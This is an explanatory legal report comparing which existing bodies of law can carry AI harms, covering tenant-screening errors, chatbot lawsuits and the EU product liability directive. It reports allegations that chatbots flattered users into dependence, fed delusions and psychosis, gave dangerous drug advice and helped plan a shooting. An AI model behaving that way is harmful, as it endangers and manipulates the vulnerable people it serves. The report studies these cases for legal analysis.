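# Which existing law should carry AI harms: tort, anti-discrimination, data protection, consumer and criminal law compared

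## What it means for a law to carry an AI harm

Landlords use AI systems to help choose tenants, employers to help choose staff and insurers to help assess claims, and millions of people ask chatbots about their health and money. Sometimes such a system injures a person, misjudges or deceives them, or exposes their private information, and often no statute written for AI gives that person a claim. Lawyers and regulators then turn to older law. Five bodies of it matter most: tort law, under which an injured person sues whoever wrongfully caused the injury; anti-discrimination law; data protection law, which limits what organisations may do with information about people; consumer protection law; and criminal law. Each is a route for pursuing a harm, with its own rules on who can bring a case, what they must prove and what can result.

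In this report, a law carries an AI harm when somebody is entitled to bring the case, can get the evidence to prove it, and obtains a result that matters. Supporters of lighter AI regulation in the United States argue that existing consumer law already covers the most worrying risks. *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) examines that claim sector by sector. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI.

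### From an injury to a case

An invented example helps define the terms. Rosa applies to rent a flat, and the landlord pays a screening company for a report on her. The company's files list one old, dismissed arrest three times. From these files, its software produces a score of 41 out of 100 and the word "decline". The landlord sees only the score and rejects her. Rosa pays a second application fee elsewhere and takes a flat that costs $150 a month more. Over a one-year lease, the error costs her about $1,900.

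Each step has counterparts in practice. *Digital Denials*, a report from the US National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), describes companies that merge eviction filings, criminal records and credit history into a score, which is sometimes all the landlord receives. NCLC's *FCRA Remedies When Criminal Records Lead to Rental Denials* lists duplicate entries for a single arrest among the typical errors.

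If Rosa goes to court, she is the claimant (Americans say plaintiff), and whoever she sues is the defendant. To win, she has to prove every fact on a fixed list. Lawyers call these facts the elements of the claim. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* lists three for a claim over a defective product: the product was defective, the claimant suffered damage, and the defect caused the damage.

When the evidence on a fact is insufficient or contradictory, the party who bears the burden of proof suffers the consequences of not proving it (*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, 2025). That party is usually the claimant. The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. American and Canadian civil courts require each element to be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges in much of continental Europe apply a stricter standard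 in civil cases than American and Canadian civil courts do.

When a case succeeds, the injured person or the public gets a remedy, such as money, a corrected decision, deletion of data, or an order to change the system.

### Who brings the case, and against whom

In private enforcement, the injured person sues, either alone or in a class action, which is one suit on behalf of many people. In public enforcement, a regulator, attorney general or prosecutor acts. Most of the five areas of law allow some of both. Even tort, the most private of them, lets a state sue to end a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public.

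Public enforcement spares victims the cost of suing, but it depends on an official having the will and the staff to act. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which governs automated decisions about housing, jobs, credit and similar matters from January 1, 2027, lets only the state's attorney general enforce its disclosure, record-keeping and review duties. The attorney general must normally give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before going to court. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, a law firm's guide, gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for the first fiscal year.

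The defendant may be a developer, the firm that builds or trains the AI system, or a deployer, the firm or public body that uses it on people. In Rosa's case, the screening company is the developer and the landlord is the deployer. Statutes define these roles slightly differently. Colorado's definition of a developer also covers firms that sell or license a decision tool, or that modify a system so substantially that it becomes one. The EU's AI Act uses the term "provider" instead of "developer", and the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* includes a firm that has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name.

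### One rejected applicant, five routes

**Tort.** Rosa sues the screening company for negligence, which is harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. She must show that the company owed her that care, that a careful company would have caught the triple entry, and that she lost the flat because of the error. If she succeeds, she recovers her extra rent and fees. But her loss is purely financial, and RAILS's *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI* points out that many European states allow no tort damages for such losses, while strict product liability, which needs no proof of carelessness, mostly covers bodily injury and damaged property.

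Under **anti-discrimination law**, Rosa, a fair housing organisation or a government agency can bring the case if she belongs to a protected group. They can argue disparate impact (called indirect discrimination in the EU and adverse effect discrimination in Canada), which means that a neutral-looking rule, here the score, disadvantages her group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. A court could award her damages and grant an injunction ordering the defendant to stop or change the practice.

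**Data protection law.** Rosa can complain to a data protection authority, and in the EU she may also sue. She or the authority must show that the company used inaccurate data about her, or that it relied on a score to decide her application without the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions. She could get a copy of her file, a correction, a human review and sometimes compensation. Any fine goes to the state.

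Under **consumer protection law**, a regulator or attorney general investigates unfair or deceptive practices, meaning those that mislead consumers or cause them injury they cannot reasonably avoid. An advertisement promising "verified" records would help prove deception. The usual result is an injunction and a civil penalty, which is paid to the state and requires no criminal conviction. Consumers sometimes receive refunds.

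Under criminal law, a prosecutor must prove a forbidden act and, for most crimes, mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. Careless errors in a database would not be enough, though an executive who knowingly sold invented arrest records might face charges. Conviction brings a fine or prison, and some courts also order the offender to repay the victim.

### Three tests for the result

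Even if all five cases succeeded, their results would differ on three tests: remedies, deterrence and developer incentives. Remedies are what the injured person or the public gets. Deterrence is how much the expected legal consequences lead firms to take care beforehand, which depends on how likely and how large those consequences are. Developer incentives are a narrower test of whether the firm that built the system has a reason to build a safer one.

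A route can pass one test and fail the others. A $500,000 civil penalty might deter the whole screening industry without giving Rosa anything. An award of $1,900 would fully compensate her, but it would barely affect the screening company. If she won only against the landlord, the landlord might start reading the underlying files or switch vendors, but the company could keep selling the same software to everyone else.

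Brennen and colleagues observe that general consumer statutes in US states are typically reactive, with no duty to audit an algorithm, disclose its data or assess its impact in advance. Under such a statute, a firm's only legal reason to check its system is the prospect of a later case, so anything that makes cases harder to bring also weakens prevention.

### Why AI strains all five routes

Rosa's example is easy because the reader knows about the triple entry, while Rosa would see, at most, the number 41. According to TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), a study by a California advocacy group, the predictive products on the market combine an applicant's records with market data, other renters' outcomes and even social media profiles, and their makers do not fully disclose the mix. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) stresses that a negligence claimant must prove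 what the defendant should have done differently, and a person who cannot trace a score back to a design choice cannot identify a careless step. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the result as harsh, because the claimant loses for want of proof even where the defendant very probably made some mistake. Discrimination claims face the same problem. TechEquity imagines software that rates a single mother with a young boy as a likely source of property damage. US housing law protects families with children, but if neither she nor the landlord knows why the rating was low, no one will challenge it.

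The defendant usually holds the evidence a claimant needs. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) describe a "Catch-22" in disputes over access to automated systems. A court will order a firm to open its system only if the claimant explains why she needs to see inside, and she often cannot explain that without having seen inside. They list seven things that firms have and claimants lack: the model, its data, its documentation, its usage logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. They also report that defendants in 24 proceedings asked for the source code of a program that American prosecutors use to interpret DNA traces, and courts refused in 21. Those were criminal defendants challenging the prosecution's evidence, so the ratio does not predict how courts would treat a housing claim. It does show how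 readily judges accept a description of a method in place of the code. A description can leave out important details. When a court forced the release of the code of another DNA program built on the same method, an audit found an undocumented design choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt.

Legislators can shift part of this burden. *Defective by Design* explains that, under the EU's new product liability directive, a claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes proposals to go further and presume an AI system defective until its maker proves otherwise. The directive entered into force in December 2024, but member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, so courts have had little chance to test its disclosure rule.

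Several firms are also involved, and each can blame another. Rosa's landlord can argue that the software only advised; the screening company can reply that the landlord decided, and that the error came from whoever supplied the court records. Cen and colleagues found that an insurer, a health company and the Canadian government had all argued that staff made the real decisions. In the United States, that defence can also defeat a class action, because the members need a common question and may lack one if staff judged each case separately. However, TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025), a survey of about 600 landlords in California, Georgia and North Carolina, found that 36.5% followed the screening recommendation without further review. That figure is self-reported, and the group warns that its samples in Georgia and North Carolina were modest.

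Lawmakers have to decide how liable firms share the cost of compensation. Under Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, courts hearing state discrimination claims assign the developer and deployer their relative shares of fault, and the developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for. The act also voids contract terms that pass the cost of a firm's own discriminatory conduct to the other party. The EU directive deals first with the injured person, who collects once. The firm that paid may then recover from the others who are liable, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

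The last strain comes before any lawyer is involved, because few renters know which company screened them. When TechEquity asked roughly 2,200 renters in the three states, 3% could name the company. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a landlord who rejects someone because of a screening report to name the company that supplied it, but Nassau Suffolk Law Services, a legal aid group in New York, notes that an applicant cannot sue a landlord who fails to do so. Without the name, Rosa cannot request her file, the three arrests stay in it, and the next landlord may get the same score. Even applicants who learn the name seldom pursue the matter. The Leadership Conference (2026), a coalition of US civil rights groups, says in its advice to landlords that most applicants lack the time or resources to appeal.

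No lawyer could profitably hire a software expert to recover $1,900. If the same fault hit 5,000 applicants, they would lose $9.5 million in total, but if ten of them sued and won in full, the company would pay only $19,000. That scale is plausible, since The Leadership Conference's *AI + Tenant Screening* reports that more than 90 percent of landlords require screening.

### How to read an enforcement record

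The evidence on how the routes perform comes largely from enforcement records: published complaints, settlements, judgments and fines. They need careful reading.

Most settlements contain no admission of wrongdoing, and no court has decided what happened. A firm may pay because it is at fault or because a trial would cost more than the settlement. Lawmakers sometimes accept this uncertainty deliberately. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* cites the US vaccine injury fund, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government never finds that the vaccine caused the injury. The timing of a settlement can still be informative. Cen and colleagues report that when courts forced disclosure and clear flaws came to light, settlement often followed, so a settlement just after a disclosure order is better evidence of a flawed system than one in the first month. Dismissals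 are also ambiguous, because some of the claims were bad and others failed because the claimant never got access to the evidence.

Published sums give a skewed picture of what victims receive. US class settlements are public because a judge must approve them, while individual settlements are often confidential, so an average of the known figures mostly reflects class settlements. One settlement can also limit what another enforcer may claim. In litigation over alleged rent-fixing through RealPage's pricing software, Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that a federal judge let five attorneys general seek civil fines and injunctions but barred claims on behalf of their residents, because private plaintiffs had already settled. The public enforcement record alone would therefore not show that renters received compensation.

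A fine should be cited with its date and status, because a court may reduce or annul it years after the regulator announces it, while people keep citing the original figure. Only a fine that has survived appeal, or that the firm has accepted, shows what that area of law can achieve.

The cases nobody brings are the hardest to allow for. The *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) in the United States, counts 20,805 housing discrimination complaints of all kinds in 2025, down 13% from 24,001 in 2024. NFHA denies that discrimination declined. Funding cuts forced some of the local groups that take complaints to close for a time and most to cut services, and the federal housing department withheld its own figures. NFHA represents those groups and has an interest in their funding, but a complaint total does depend on how many offices are open to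 receive complaints as well as on how many people landlords discriminate against.

Counts of lawsuits also miss violations that firms correct before anyone sues. If a Colorado firm repairs a violation within its 60 days, there is no lawsuit to count. To address this, the legislature ordered the attorney general to report each January, from 2028, how many firms received a chance to cure and how many failed to use it. The subsection requiring these reports expires on January 1, 2030, which leaves time for two of them.

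## Tort and product liability

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal for small claims, decided a tort case about a chatbot's false answer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but the airline gave no such refunds after travel. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was for the excess fare and the rest for interest and fees.

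*Moffatt v. Air Canada* was a negligence case in which all four elements were easy to prove. The airline owed its customers a duty of care over what it told them, and it breached that duty by not taking reasonable steps to keep its chatbot accurate. The chatbot's wrong answer caused the loss, since Moffatt relied on it and had a screenshot. The damage was the difference between two fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why a customer should trust one page of an airline's website less than another, so the link to the correct policy did not help the airline.

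Negligence is usually hard to prove in AI cases. Most of the large ones concern deaths, the defendant is usually a developer that never dealt with the victim in person, and the parties dispute every element of the claim. Plaintiffs in the United States therefore tend to add a strict product liability claim, which does not require proof of carelessness but has its own difficulties.

### Duty, when someone else does the harm

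A firm owes a duty of care to people whom its own conduct could foreseeably injure. A carmaker plainly owes one to drivers and pedestrians, so the duty is easy to establish for driving systems. With chatbots, plaintiffs often accuse the developer of failing to stop somebody else from doing harm, and American and Canadian courts do not normally require anyone to prevent a stranger's crime unless a special relationship exists. Since a 1976 ruling, for example, a California therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

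Two mass shootings now test how far such exceptions go. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two men and injured six other people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Survivors and relatives allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, describes one such federal suit, against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies. OpenAI's first line of defence was about duty. As Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports, the company told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. (Florida has also opened a criminal investigation.)

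OpenAI knew more in the second case. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the town's secondary school. OpenAI has acknowledged that it had earlier banned her ChatGPT account over what she wrote there, and that she got round the ban by opening a second account. The government of British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leadership refused (Weichel 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). No court has tested that allegation. Seven of the families made a similar allegation when they sued in San Francisco in April 2026. They accuse OpenAI of negligence for staying silent and of supplying a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT (Michigan Public 2026).

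If the allegation is true, OpenAI cannot say about Tumbler Ridge what it says about Florida. The judge would still have to decide whether knowing about a threat obliges a software company to call the police. If the duty arises only from actual knowledge, companies could reduce their legal risk by not reviewing users' conversations. Judges could avoid that by asking what a careful company should have known, but then every chatbot firm would have a legal reason to read more private conversations and report more harmless people.

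### Breach, without an agreed standard

To prove breach, the claimant has to say what a careful firm would have done differently. Judges usually look at regulations and industry practice, though neither settles the matter, and for AI there is little of either. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024), written by a committee of lawyers, engineers and a physician, found standards still too unsettled for it to recommend what the duty of care should specifically require. It instead listed practices that recur in policy documents from several countries, including independent validation, continuous risk assessment, logging and post-release monitoring. A claimant could use the list as a benchmark, and a developer that had followed all of it would have a fair defence.

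The committee also declined to judge a machine as if it were a careless person. In a case about a driving system, a jury would do better to ask whether the engineers took reasonable care in designing, testing and updating it than whether a human driver would have braked in time. A system that crashes less often than people do may still have a fault that its engineers knew about and left in place.

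Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases try to establish the standard of care from what the developer can already do. The leading example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. The family points out that OpenAI can detect and stop conversations, and does so when users ask for copyrighted material, yet did not stop Adam's conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. This is a good argument because it needs no outside expert to show what was feasible. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT refused many of Adam's requests and referred him to crisis lines, relatives or other help more than 100 times. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) sets out both positions. A jury could accept every fact in OpenAI's answer and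 still find a breach because a careful company would have ended the conversations much earlier.

### Proving what caused the harm

To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's fault, and that the fault was closely enough connected to the harm for the law to treat it as a cause.

Causation is very hard to prove in suicide cases because, as Calvert notes, many factors influence each death. In Raine, OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and cites problems he had before he used it. Even good statistics might not be enough for the families to win. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 100,000 heavy users would have died by suicide in a year anyway, and that a design fault raises the number to 15. The fault caused five of the fifteen deaths, so for any one family the probability that it was responsible is one third.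 Civil courts require a probability of more than one half, so all fifteen families would lose, including the five whose child died because of the fault. In general, if a fault multiplies a risk by R, the probability that it caused a given case is 1 − 1/R, which exceeds one half only when R is greater than 2. Some American courts have applied this threshold in drug and chemical cases.

Unlike people poisoned by a chemical, chatbot plaintiffs have a record of every word exchanged, which can separate one user from the average. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). Tech Justice Law (2026), the litigation group that filed the case with a partner firm, says that Mathias had no history of mental illness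 and that the police found no family or emotional cause. If that holds up, it removes the most obvious rival explanations. But a transcript can show only what the chatbot wrote and how the user replied, not what he would have done without the chatbot.

Other injuries are easier to trace. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, alleges that ChatGPT recommended a mixture of drugs to him on the day of his overdose. Toxicology can show whether that mixture caused the overdose. Whether he would have taken it without the advice remains open, but the chat log is strong evidence on that question.

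The second part of causation concerns intervening acts, which are acts by someone other than the defendant that come between the defendant's conduct and the harm. In many American states, a suicide traditionally broke the chain of responsibility unless the defendant had caused the state of mind that led to it or had a duty to prevent it. A third person's unforeseeable crime may also break the chain. Both rules help developers, because a chatbot can rarely injure anyone unless a person acts on its words.

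The plaintiffs reply that the chatbot shaped the act. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her (Fortune (2025)). She was not the user, so nobody can argue that she misused the product or ignored its warnings. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge has allowed a second suit over the killing to proceed alongside the estate's case in state court. That ruling decided only where the parties may litigate and did not address causation.

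Jurors have already considered an intervening act in a driving case, *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran past a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo argued that Tesla let Autopilot run on roads the system was not designed for, and that its marketing encouraged drivers to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs were unusually lucky with the evidence, because a specialist working for them recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find.

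In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found both responsible, McGee for 67% and Tesla for 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the figure is provisional until an appeal court rules. The jury's reasoning is still useful to chatbot plaintiffs, since the driver's obvious carelessness reduced the manufacturer's share without eliminating it. The analogy is limited, because a driver-assistance system should anticipate inattention like McGee's, whereas the Florida gunman acted on purpose.

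Damage, the last element, is a problem mainly when nobody has died. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued in October 2026 with the Habib family's lawyers, say that months of conversation with ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, from which they are now recovering. Psychiatry does not recognise "AI psychosis" as a disorder, and Calvert thinks such claims would be stronger if it did. Canadian courts already compensate serious and prolonged psychological injury, with or without a recognised diagnosis.

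### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability applies only if the defendant sold a product. A car, including its software, is clearly a product, but the makers of a chatbot that runs on remote servers and delivers text see it as more like a service.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the most important American ruling so far on product liability for AI. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at 14 after long, sometimes sexualised conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued the company behind the Character.AI app, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in the Middle District of Florida, let the product claims proceed. Lawyers disagree about how much she decided. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, write that the court treated the chatbot as a product insofar as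 the claims arose from its design and not from ideas or expression. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The first reading is closer to the text of the order, but the second is fairly cautious about its weight, because the judge was deciding only whether Garcia had pleaded enough to continue, no jury heard evidence, and other courts need not follow the ruling.

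In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State shooting. It argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A related California case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, gives OpenAI some support. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court would not extend product liability to addictive features of Meta's and YouTube's platforms. In March 2026, however, the jury found both companies negligent for designing those features, which harmed young users. Plaintiffs with good evidence of carelessness may therefore win even if a court decides that the software is not a product. That decision matters much more to plaintiffs who cannot reconstruct what the company's engineers did.

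A product liability claimant must also prove a defect, usually in the design or the warnings. American courts use two main tests for design. Under one, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and courts often consider whether a safer alternative was feasible. California accepts both, and its version of the second favours claimants because the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury.

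In the cases against OpenAI, the plaintiffs list features that they say made users psychologically dependent. These include a memory that stored intimate details, human mannerisms that suggested empathy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user felt, and replies that kept the conversation going. The list is in the lawyers' memorandum accompanying the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Engineers can change each of these features, as a design claim requires, but the same features also make the product useful. Memory saves users from repeating themselves, and a warm tone may comfort one lonely person while isolating another. Driving systems are a simpler case, since nobody values Autopilot running on roads it cannot handle.

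### Speech and platform immunity

American developers can raise First Amendment defences that would be unfamiliar in Canada or Europe. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government interference, and a court's damages award counts as interference. If a chatbot's output is protected speech, most tort claims over it would fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's strict test for incitement to violence. Calvert believes the output is protected. Judge Conway wrote in Garcia that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", at least at that early stage. In Florida, a widow whose husband died in the university shooting has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

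Plaintiffs try to avoid the problem by challenging a product's design rather than its content. This worked in the social media cases, where endless scrolling and notifications affect users whatever the posts contain. The line between design and content is less clear with chatbots. A tendency to flatter is a property of the model its developer trained, but it reaches users only as sentences, so a judge could plausibly call it speech. The plaintiffs' best examples are therefore design choices that involve no message, such as omitting age checks or letting a conversation continue after the system's own filters have flagged it.

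The other defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It protects a forum that hosts a user's defamatory post. A chatbot writes its own sentences, so its developer has a weak argument that somebody else provided them. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case. Developers may have more success where a chatbot only repeats a passage from a website.

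A defence may succeed too late to spare the company the burden of litigation. Ulmer and colleagues, whose firm publishes advice for defendants, point out that once a claim survives the first motion, the plaintiff can demand records of design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments. The pressure to settle grows from then on, whatever the odds at trial.

### What American plaintiffs have obtained

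In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas. They disclosed no terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The families presumably received money, but the settlement ended the case closest to deciding whether a chatbot can be a defective product.

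On February 3, 2026, California judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Coordination puts cases from several counties before one judge, who can manage both the preliminary stages and the trials. The parties argue common legal questions once and share documents, but each family keeps its own claim, unlike in a class action. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raine family and the bank acting for Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. One reason for their opposition was delay, since Raine had been moving ahead on its own and the order froze any new challenge to the pleadings and any motion over evidence until a coordinating judge took charge.

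The proceedings have since grown more than they have progressed. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. Four more individual suits followed on October 14, and their lawyers expect them to join the proceedings. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts thirteen new complaints against the company in two days that month, eight of them from state attorneys general, who rely mainly on consumer law. On December 1, KQED described families who were still finding out whether the law can hold the developer responsible, and none has won a judgment.

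A claim for protection produced a faster result. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, saying that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he was using it to harass her. Within about a week, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She had to prove only enough to justify a temporary order, not her whole case. The order left the product unchanged, but it probably helped a person in danger more than damages would have three years later.

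### Why British Columbia sued in California

The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. Thirty witnesses to the shooting had announced suits at the start of that month, adding to the families' cases. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) quotes the province's premier, David Eby, blaming the company for walking away from mediation. The province says any money it wins will support the town, including a new school.

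Attorney General Niki Sharma explained the choice of court by saying that OpenAI decided in the United States not to call the police. OpenAI wants the families' cases to go to British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. It argues that the shooting involves local policing, mental health care, firearms rules and schools. The argument is serious, though it also suits the company.

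Sharma did not mention evidence or money, but both are reasons to sue in California. OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat records. Before an American trial, a plaintiff can question many of a company's employees under oath, whereas the rules in British Columbia normally allow a plaintiff to question only one representative. Canadian courts also cap damages for pain and suffering. The Supreme Court set the cap at C$100,000 in 1978, and with inflation it is now under C$500,000. American juries have no such general limit, as the Tesla case showed. Even if the plaintiffs win the dispute over location, they may not get all of these advantages, because a judge in San Francisco can still apply Canadian law to some of the questions.

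### Proposals for Canadian law

A Canadian who sues in a common-law province cannot claim strict product liability, because these provinces treat product liability as a branch of negligence. The British Columbia Law Institute recommended keeping this approach. Under its proposal, developers would owe the same duty as the manufacturer of a complex product, including to people who never bought the product, and courts would judge operators by ordinary negligence.

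Its main argument against strict liability is that firms would lose the incentive to improve, since they would pay however careful they were. But a firm that must pay for every injury would still save $2 million by running a $1 million test that prevents $3 million in expected injury costs. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University quoted by JURIST, makes a better argument. He argues that courts see the victim but not the many people a system helps, so liability without fault could discourage systems that do more good than harm.

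The institute did recognise that fault is hard to prove, and it proposed letting courts infer that carelessness caused the harm if three conditions hold. The claimant must prove that the system's output caused the harm. The evidence as a whole must not show that the defendants took reasonable care, or support an explanation consistent with reasonable care. The system must also be so opaque that nobody could fairly expect the claimant to identify a specific mistake. Any defendant can avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care.

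This would help a patient whom a diagnostic system misclassified for reasons that no one can reconstruct. It would do little for the Raines, who could not use the inference until they had proved the first condition, that ChatGPT's output caused the death. Under a second proposal, on foreseeability, a developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody predicted a particular strange output, because unpredictability is a known risk of these systems. The institute drafted both proposals so that judges could adopt them without a statute.

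### The European Union's new directive

EU legislation has settled several points that American judges still dispute. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. The cutoff is less clear for software that changes constantly, because a version substantially modified by an update or continued learning counts as newly marketed. A chatbot released in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major retraining.

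The directive names software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems that people use through the cloud. The same passage says that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. A developer whose chatbot gave someone fatal advice will surely argue that the advice was information. European courts may therefore face their own version of the American dispute over design and content.

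The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Courts must protect trade secrets when they order disclosure, but if the defendant disobeys an order, they presume that the product was defective. They also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use, such as a car that brakes hard on an empty motorway. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, they presume the causal link.

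The further presumption that matters most for AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. If the claimant shows that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, the court presumes it and the manufacturer must disprove it. This goes further than the Canadian proposal because it can cover the link between the system and the injury. It is uncertain how far the presumption would help in a suicide case, where the difficulty of proof comes from the person's mind as much as from the software. National judges will have to decide whether that counts as technical or scientific complexity.

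A third party's contribution to the damage also matters less than in the United States. It does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, although the victim's own fault may. If the Benavides family and Angulo had sued under this rule, they could together have collected the whole $129 million from Tesla, leaving Tesla to recover McGee's share from him. They would not have received the $200 million in punitive damages, because the directive does not provide for them.

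The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy. Hill and Works might therefore have a claim, but Rosa, the rejected flat-hunter with the triple arrest record, would not, however defective the score. Manufacturers can avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. They can also argue that the defect probably arose after they marketed the product, but not if their own software update caused it.

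Germany's government approved its bill to write the directive into national law in December 2025, a year before the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot invoke the directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. If that is not enough, the claimant's remedy is to sue the state for the delay.

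In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people whom the product directive leaves out. For claims based on fault, it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, in certain cases, that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between governments and the European Parliament, and it did so later that year. Claimants with losses outside the product directive therefore depend on national fault rules and must prove the developer's mistake with whatever evidence those rules let them obtain.

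## Anti-discrimination law

Tort law often gives no remedy to someone whose only loss is being refused a job or a flat. Anti-discrimination law covers the refusal itself, and the claimant need not prove that anyone was careless. She does have to connect the refusal to a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability.

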